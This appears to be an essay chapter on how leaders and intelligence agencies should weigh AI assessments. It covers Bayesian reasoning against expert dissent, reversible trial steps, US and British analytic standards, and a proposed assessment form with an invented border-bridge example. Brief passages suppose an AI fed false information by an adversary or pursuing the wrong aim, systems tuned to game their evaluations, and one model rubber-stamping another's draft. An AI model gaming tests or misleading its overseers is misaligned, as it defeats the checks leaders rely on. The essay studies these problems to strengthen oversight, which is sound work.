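How much the experts' opposition should count depends on how independent they are. Suppose a plan seems equally likely to succeed or fail before anyone gives an opinion. The AI, which judges 95% of plans correctly, says it will work. Five experts, who each judge 80% of plans correctly, say it will fail.

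| The five experts' opinions are worth | Probability that the plan will work |
|---|---|
| One independent opinion | 83% |
| Two independent opinions | 54% |
| Five independent opinions | 2% |

A leader should ask why the experts object. Five objections based on the same doctrine may be little more evidence against a plan than one. If a logistics officer says the fuel will run out and a diplomat says an ally will close its ports, their reasons are separate, and either problem alone could make the plan fail.

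Even an 83% chance of success may be too low to justify acting. If a failed plan would be 20 times as bad as a missed opportunity, the leader should act only if the chance of success is above about 95%. The AI's 95% record may also come mostly from plans that the experts supported, with only a few cases in which they all disagreed with the AI.

Leaders have other reasons to refuse the AI's advice. An adversary may have fed the AI false information, or the AI may be pursuing the wrong aim, such as winning a battle with losses the country would never accept. A leader also has to justify the decision to the people it harms, and the AI's record of usually being right is a poor justification for sending soldiers to their deaths.

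Hill and Blair would let an AI plan reach the commander only if several independently developed AIs agreed on it, and would call in people when the AIs diverged. They compare this with artillery units, which fire only when separate calculations match. Divergence is a good reason to call in a person, but models share so many errors that their agreement is a much weaker reason to proceed. The artillery comparison is also limited, because gunners know the physics of a shell's flight and can watch where it lands.

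Refusing the AI's advice is the better default when the feared disaster is irreversible and the leader can survive without the promised gain. Following the advice deserves serious consideration when the experts also expect disaster from every alternative, or when part of the plan can be tried safely first.

### Starting with a reversible step

Grant had already made an unplanned trial of living off the land. In December 1862 Confederate cavalry destroyed his supply depot at Holly Springs, Mississippi, and he had to feed his army from the surrounding country. He wrote in his memoirs that he was amazed at how much food there was and that he used the lesson later in the Vicksburg campaign. Sherman's objection about supplies was partly a question of fact, and Grant already had some evidence on it.

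Leaders can arrange similar trials deliberately. Suppose an AI recommends withdrawing all troops from a disputed border and predicts that the rival will withdraw too, while every expert expects an invasion. The government could move back one battalion that can return within two days. Before the move, the AI gives a 90% chance that the rival will reduce its own forces within a week, and the experts give 20%. A leader who initially finds the two views equally believable should then give the AI's view a probability of 82% if the rival reduces its forces within the week (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2)) and 11% if it doesn't (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8)).

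The result would not settle what happens after a full withdrawal. A rival that plans to invade has good reason to reward the first step, so the experts should say in advance what they would expect to see if the rival were setting a trap. The trial can also reveal a plan that depends on surprise. Even the first step may not be reversible, because a rival could seize the empty hilltop in one day while the battalion may need two to return.

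Some actions cannot be tried on a small scale first. A government cannot launch part of a nuclear strike to see how the enemy responds. It can still test some of the claims behind the AI's recommendation, for example by checking whether its radars detect the reported objects.

### Preparing time for checks

Leaders drop checks under time pressure because checks, unlike actions, usually have no deadline. Israel's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, woke at 3.30 a.m. on 7 October 2023 to a briefing on suspicious signs from Gaza. He ordered military intelligence to review its information without assuming that Hamas wanted to avoid war. According to Hanauer and Connell, this was the first known request from a senior leader for such a review on Gaza. Hamas attacked about three hours later. The devil's-advocate unit had made the same argument ten days earlier, when there was still time to investigate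 it.

An organisation can therefore do much of its questioning before a crisis. Staff can write a case against each major assumption and list the events that would make that case more believable. They can also decide in advance whom to call, at any hour, for an independent report. AI is well suited to keeping these files current. An official can then spend the first hour of a crisis checking the new evidence instead of coming up with alternatives.

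Leaders can also approve small, reversible precautions in advance. Lieutenant Colonel Meir Ohayon, whose battalion was among the first to respond on 7 October, said that one hour's warning would have let him alert local guards, close the approach roads and have his soldiers equipped and outside. If being caught unprepared is 1,000 times as harmful as issuing such an alert, the alert is worthwhile at any probability of attack above about 0.1%. Frequent false alarms make soldiers careless, which would raise that threshold, but it would still be far below the threshold for attacking first.

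Automated checks also save time. Hill and Blair favour them because they expect AI-enabled warfare to move too fast for people to supervise. They cite a 2024 simulation of a Taiwan crisis in which leaders slowed their decisions to question an AI's reasoning. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the questions could have uncovered and what harm the delay would have done.

Officers also need practice working without the AI, or they will have no independent judgment to compare with its advice. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) want military academies to train officers to challenge AI advice and to keep non-digital procedures as a fallback. An exercise could give a commander ten minutes to respond to a persuasive but false AI warning, to see which checks the staff drop first.

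When AI advice includes a deadline, such as a strike that must begin within the hour, the leader should ask what will become impossible after that deadline and who has confirmed it. A missile in flight sets a real deadline, but an estimate that the enemy "may soon disperse" is another unverified assessment, and the leader should not drop the other checks because of it.

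## Standards for AI assessments given to leaders

Staff are less likely to drop a check under pressure if a rule requires it. American and British intelligence agencies have rules for the assessments their analysts write, and the American agencies have begun to extend theirs to AI. So far the new rules deal more with citing and labelling AI than with checking whether its answers are true.

### What American rules require

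Intelligence Community Directive 203, the source of the American probability scale, requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine "tradecraft" standards. Analysts must:

1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods
2. express and explain their uncertainty
3. separate the intelligence itself from their assumptions and judgments
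4. consider alternative explanations
5. address what matters to the reader and what the analysis implies
6. argue clearly and logically
7. explain whether and why a judgment has changed since earlier reports
8. make accurate judgments
9. use maps, charts and images where these help.

The standards require analysts to state any assumption their argument depends on, explain what would follow if it were false, and name events that would change their judgment. Analysts must not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. Each agency has to review its reports against the standards and train its analysts in them every year, and an ombuds hears complaints about bias or political pressure. But ODNI does not explicitly require agencies to count how often their forecasts come true, and the directive does not mention AI.

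A newer rule, Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, treats AI tools as sources that analysts must cite. ODNI first issued it in 2017 and added AI in December 2024. It covers public information such as news articles, commercial information such as purchased satellite images, and the intelligence that analysts produce from them. The standard supplements ODNI's general directive on citing sources, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. According to Federal News Network, the 2017 version was not public, but companies and universities can use the new one.

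Pangea Research's guide to the standard explains that a model's results can change with its version, prompt or settings, so a citation has to record such details. Zubic's *ICS 206–01* adds the origin of the training data and performance measures such as recall, the share of true cases that a system flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are true. The AI in the invented ship case had 90% recall but 27% precision, so a citation needs both.

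With such a citation, readers of the report on the Chinese ship would have known that a chatbot had identified the cargo, but not whether the identification was right. The standard also covers only open and commercial material, while the chatbot had drawn on secret intercepts as well. GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* reports that Jason Barrett, who oversees open-source intelligence across the agencies, called the standard the first of several updates.

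The broadest rule is Intelligence Community Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It makes staff responsible for any analysis they derive from AI and requires that they be able to challenge and reject a model's findings. Agencies must audit their AI systems, test them for unexpected changes in performance, and list their models in a registry. They must also tell recipients when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" data, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it.

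Only the directive's risk-management rules apply to free public AI tools that agencies use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. The disclosure rule therefore does not cover an analyst who consults such a chatbot, even though the chatbot's answer may need more checking than one from a government system.

ODNI does not appear to have revised these rules in 2026. Its public page *IC Analytic Standards* lists June 2023 as the last time the director of national intelligence approved the analytic standards. The Federation of American Scientists' list of public rules, *Intelligence Community Directives*, showed no newer version of Directive 203 or the sourcing standard as of July 2026. But the list omits some earlier amendments, so it may also be missing a recent one.

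The United States has no common rule for how to verify an AI answer before others act on it. Directive 505 leaves each agency to design its own process, and the armed forces have no joint guidelines even for selecting targets, according to CNN's sources, cited in The Maritime Executive. In October 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, recommended that the Pentagon define roles in the forum where its officials are supposed to resolve problems with responsible AI. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February.

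### British standards

Britain created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment after the Butler Review of the intelligence on Iraq. Its Common Analytical Standards require analysis to be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. In a 2024 report for the Alan Turing Institute, Hughes and colleagues examined how AI affects these standards. They drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 people, as well as the exercise with 16 senior officials.

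They argue that refusing to use AI could itself breach the standards. If a model can find patterns in more data than analysts could read, analysis without it is not comprehensive. But a model that selects documents may keep searching familiar material, which also makes the analysis less comprehensive. Auditing is harder when nobody can trace how a model reached its answer, and checking by hand may use up the time the AI saved.

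In 2024 Britain's government had no agreed minimum technical standards for its AI systems and no process for certifying that a system met set requirements.

### Two proposals from 2024

Besides the training and briefings mentioned earlier, Hughes and colleagues want standard terms for the limitations of AI, and guidance on when an assessment must mention that analysts used AI. They say the assessment should make sense to someone with no technical knowledge, with details of the system's performance available on request. Under their proposal, a central programme would accredit AI systems for security, robustness and transparency, while each organisation would judge whether a system suits a particular problem.

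That division of work is sensible because a secure and generally accurate system may still be bad at answering a leader's particular question. Their proposal for a single rating of "statistical confidence" is less convincing. Analysts would reduce the technical measures to the model's accuracy and past consistency, then combine the two. But a model that makes the same mistake every time would score perfectly on consistency. The rating would also hide whether the evidence was weak, the experts disagreed or new information was about to arrive, distinctions that Friedman and Zeckhauser wanted leaders to see.

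*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) focuses on the analyst. McMahon, an American intelligence analyst who wrote the paper at Harvard's Belfer Center, works out what an AI tool would have to do to meet two of the nine standards, those on separating facts from judgments and considering alternatives. The tool would need to cite the original documents, quote them exactly, and keep its assumptions consistent unless new evidence changed them.

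He gives the example of a suspected spy under surveillance. The officers report that the suspect drove through red lights and the wrong way down a one-way street. An AI summary should give these facts before it suggests that the suspect was trying to lose the officers, and should cite a source for what such behaviour usually means. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusion. It should also explain why the alternatives it considered were less persuasive.

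McMahon also requires the tool's judgments to be plausible and to fit the evidence. This is a weak standard, since the Israeli belief in 1973 that Egypt would not attack was also plausible, and language models are very good at producing plausible explanations.

He proposes adding a paragraph to Directive 203 that would require analysts to rely on their independent judgment when they use generative AI, and to be able to explain their reasoning. This would guard against analysts copying a model's answer. But the best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as expert human forecasters on many public questions, so an analyst who always replaces the model's estimate with their own may make the assessment worse. It would be better for analysts to record both estimates and check later which was more accurate.

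McMahon's paragraph does not appear in the latest public version of Directive 203, but Directive 505 adopted much of its substance seven months after his paper. It makes people accountable for analysis that uses AI and calls for AI systems that let them follow the analytic standards. It also created a council of the agencies' chief AI officers, with a much wider remit than the working group on analytic standards he suggested. McMahon also wanted two committees to imagine how an AI tool might contribute to an intelligence failure, which the directive does not require.

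It is harder to tell how far Britain has followed the Turing Institute's advice. Hughes and colleagues could not discuss how widely the agencies already used AI, because their report was unclassified.

### A standard for each assessment

The standard below is a synthesis, not an official rule. Directive 203 already calls for sources, uncertainty, alternatives and events that would change a judgment. The standard adds a compulsory number, a scored record and an estimate of hidden flaws. For each item, the right-hand column gives a case in which it was missing or wrong.

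| Item | What the assessment must contain | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and date | Something an outsider could later judge true or false, with a deadline | Grok's prediction that "many" Venezuelans would celebrate |
| Probability | A number from the model and, separately, one from the responsible analyst | The "fair chance" of success at the Bay of Pigs |
| Basis and provenance | The sources and their dates, what AI did, and what a person has checked | The Chinese ship |
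| Record | The system's score on comparable questions, beside the score for always giving the base rate | British agents reporting outside their usual territory on Iraq |
| Chance of a flaw | How often audits find serious flaws, and what officials would believe if this assessment had one | NASA managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 |
| Opposing case | The best argument against the conclusion | Israel's "Concept" in 1973 |
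| What would change it | The events to watch for, their effect on the probability, and when they could be known | The inspectors' reports from Iraq in early 2003 |

If the system has no record on comparable questions, the assessment should state that instead of giving its average score on other subjects.

The harder a decision is to reverse, the stricter the requirements should be. An assessment about adding border patrols, which a government can cancel the next week, needs only the claim, the probability and the sources, and staff can check a random sample of such assessments afterwards. Calling up reserves is expensive and may alarm a neighbouring country, so an assessment about that should include all seven items and name a person who has checked the facts on which the conclusion depends.

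Before an irreversible act such as a strike, the central claim also needs support that did not come through the same AI system. Someone who has read the original reports should argue the opposing case. The leader should write down the aim of the action and a first estimate of the probability before seeing the model's estimate.

Waiting can be irreversible too, so a missing item should not automatically block action. The assessment should still go to the leader with the gap clearly stated, so the leader can judge whether acting or waiting is more dangerous. Someone other than the officials who want to act should decide how reversible the action is, because those officials have a reason to call it reversible.

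### A completed example

In this invented case, a country called Varnia is gathering troops beside a border river, the Tesk. The prime minister of the neighbouring country must decide whether to blow up the river's two bridges. This would slow an invasion, but it would strand 6,000 citizens who work on the other side, and rebuilding would take years.

| Item | Assessment of 3 May |
|---|---|
| Claim and date | At least 1,000 Varnian soldiers will cross the Tesk between 4 and 18 May, according to the border guard's log. |
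| Probability | Model: 35%. Responsible analyst, who answered first: 30%. |
| Basis and provenance | Satellite photographs from 2 May, an intercepted order from 1 May, and three informants' reports, two of which repeat the same officer. A model selected these from 400 documents, and an analyst has compared its summary with the originals. A photo interpreter who had not seen the model's answer counted about 9,000 soldiers. Nobody has confirmed that the order is genuine. Without it, the model's estimate falls to 22%. |
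| Record | The system has made 40 forecasts of troop movements, and 10 of the movements happened. Its Brier score was 0.14, against 0.19 for always saying 25%. None of the forecasts concerned Varnia. |
| Chance of a flaw | Auditors found serious flaws in 5 of 50 past assessments (10%). If this one is flawed, the best guess is 25%, because 3 of 12 similar build-ups led to a crossing. Combined estimate: 34% (0.9 × 35% + 0.1 × 25%). |
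| Opposing case | Varnia held exercises here in two of the last three Mays and then withdrew. It has not cancelled its soldiers' leave. The ministry's Varnia specialist, who has read the original reports, puts the probability at 15%. |
| What would change it | A satellite photograph at 6 a.m. tomorrow. If it shows ammunition trains at the border station (a 30% chance), the model's estimate will rise to 70%. If not, it will fall to 20%. The chance of a crossing before then is 2%. |
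| Person answerable for verification | M. Sorel, deputy head of assessments |
| Prime minister's entry | Aim: to delay an invasion by three days. First estimate, before reading the assessment: 50%. |

On the American scale, 35% counts as "unlikely", and a prime minister who read only that word might dismiss the danger. If the prime minister thinks leaving the bridges to an invader would be twice as bad as destroying them needlessly, the threshold for destroying them is 33%. That is almost exactly the combined estimate, so arguing further over whether the true figure is 30% or 35% is unlikely to settle the decision.

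The photograph is much more useful. Suppose a needless demolition counts as a loss of 1 and a failure to destroy the bridges before an invasion counts as a loss of 2. Using the model's figures, blowing up the bridges now has an expected loss of 0.65. Waiting for the photograph and then choosing has an expected loss of 0.37 (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4), plus at most 0.04 for the risk that Varnia attacks first. The prime minister should therefore wait until morning. Engineers can place the explosives tonight, since they can remove them if the photograph shows no trains.

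### What the institution must do

A ministry can fill in the record only if it scores its past assessments, and small samples can mislead it. Suppose a system gives an 80% probability to each of 50 events and 35 of them happen. The system looks overconfident, but even with perfect calibration, 35 or fewer would happen about 6% of the time. If the same 70% rate holds over 200 such events, with 140 happening, luck is no longer a believable explanation.

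A record also goes out of date. Hughes and colleagues cite a study in which 91% of machine-learning models became less accurate over time, as new data grew less like their training data. When a developer replaces a model, the ministry can run the old and new versions side by side for a few months, on questions whose answers neither can have learned in training. The ministry should also decide in advance how bad a score would lead it to suspend the system, since that is harder to agree on once a minister depends on the system.

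Staff can plant test cases to measure the system's errors, within the limits of the rule of three, and to test the people who check its work. They might change "could produce" to "confirms" in 20 drafts and count how many of the changes reviewers catch. If reviewers catch only 12, a leader should know that their approval is a weak guarantee. One official outside the team must keep a list of the planted errors and be able to stop any draft that contains one, because a leader who mistook a test draft about a nuclear cargo for a real assessment could send aircraft after a ship.

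A named person must also be accountable for verifying each assessment. An opinion article on AI assurance in The Cipher Brief argues that organisations should define what a reviewer has to verify and which decisions nobody may fully delegate to AI. Directive 505 makes staff accountable in general, but people can easily leave a general duty to someone else. The named person needs enough time, access to the original sources and the authority to stop the assessment, because otherwise they would take the blame for errors they had no means to prevent.

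The institution should record when leaders override an assessment, along with their reasons and their own probability. Suppose a system gives a 60% chance of a coup and the minister says 20%. If the coup happens, the system's Brier score for that forecast, where lower is better, is 0.16 and the minister's is 0.64. If it does not, the scores are 0.36 and 0.04. One case proves very little, but 30 or 40 would begin to show whether the minister's overrides improve on the system. Officials should keep the same records when the leader agrees with the system, so they can find out how often that agreement was a mistake. They should also mark cases in which the leader's own action may have changed the outcome.

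### Objections

The system's record, the audit results and the base rates can be ready before a crisis starts, and a model can draft most of the other items in a minute. Having a person check the facts takes longer. Many officials will think these standards too slow for a crisis. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said in 2026 that the agency could not afford to wait for a risk-free approach to new technology, because none exists (DiMolfetta 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

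If a leader has only ten minutes, staff can send the claim, its probability, what nobody has checked and when more evidence will arrive. Even that may be too much during a missile alert, so a president needs to learn beforehand how often the warning system gives false alarms.

Staff may also fill in the form without thinking. A former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments said in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used Directive 203's framework for expressing probability. AI could make it even easier to fill in a form mechanically. The CIA's planned AI "coworkers" will check drafts against the tradecraft standards, according to Particle.news' *CIA to Embed AI Coworkers in Analyst Tools After First Machine-Written Report*. One model may then approve another's weak draft because it appears to meet all nine standards.

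The best defence against rote form-filling is to ask for entries that someone can later find to be wrong. Auditors can check whether a cited document exists, and whether the next photograph changed the estimate as much as the model predicted. They can also look for entries that never vary. If every assessment for a year puts the chance of a flaw at 5%, staff are copying the number, and managers should find a way to estimate it properly or remove it from the form.

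Developers may tune a system to pass the test. If they can choose the questions, they can get a good score without improving the system. A system that correctly gives 1% to 90 events that were never likely to happen, and 50% to ten difficult ones, has an average Brier score of about 0.025. That looks excellent, although the system did no better than a coin toss on the questions that mattered. Officials who do not work for the developer should choose the questions, report results on the difficult ones separately and keep the planted cases secret. If the system does much better on planted cases than on real ones, they should trust the results on the real ones.

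False reassurance is harder to prevent. A complete form looks reliable, as the report on the Chinese ship did. A certificate of accreditation would look reliable too, since an empty claim of testing swayed even the West Point cadets. A certificate should therefore name the kinds of question it covers, and the assessment should begin with the most important unchecked fact.

Nobody has tested the form on leaders, so the form as a whole may also do more harm than good. A ministry could test it much as it would test an AI sceptic, by giving officials old assessments, some in the new form and some as ordinary briefs, and checking whether the form helps them tell which assessments were right.

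Some leaders will ignore the form. Tony Blair saw the caveats about Iraq and remained certain, and a president who questions a chatbot during a meeting receives no form. If Curlee is right that American intelligence officers are learning to keep quiet, they may also be afraid to write an honest opposing case. No internal rule can force leaders to read an assessment carefully when they have the legal authority to act.

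The standard can still bind the people who prepare the action. A military staff could refuse to launch aircraft on the basis of an AI assessment until a named person had checked its central claim, unless a superior waived the rule in writing. Under that rule, the commanders who trusted the false report about the Chinese ship would have had to ask who had read the manifest. The rule would not have stopped a president determined to board the ship, but nobody has reported that anyone was determined to do so before the false report arrived.
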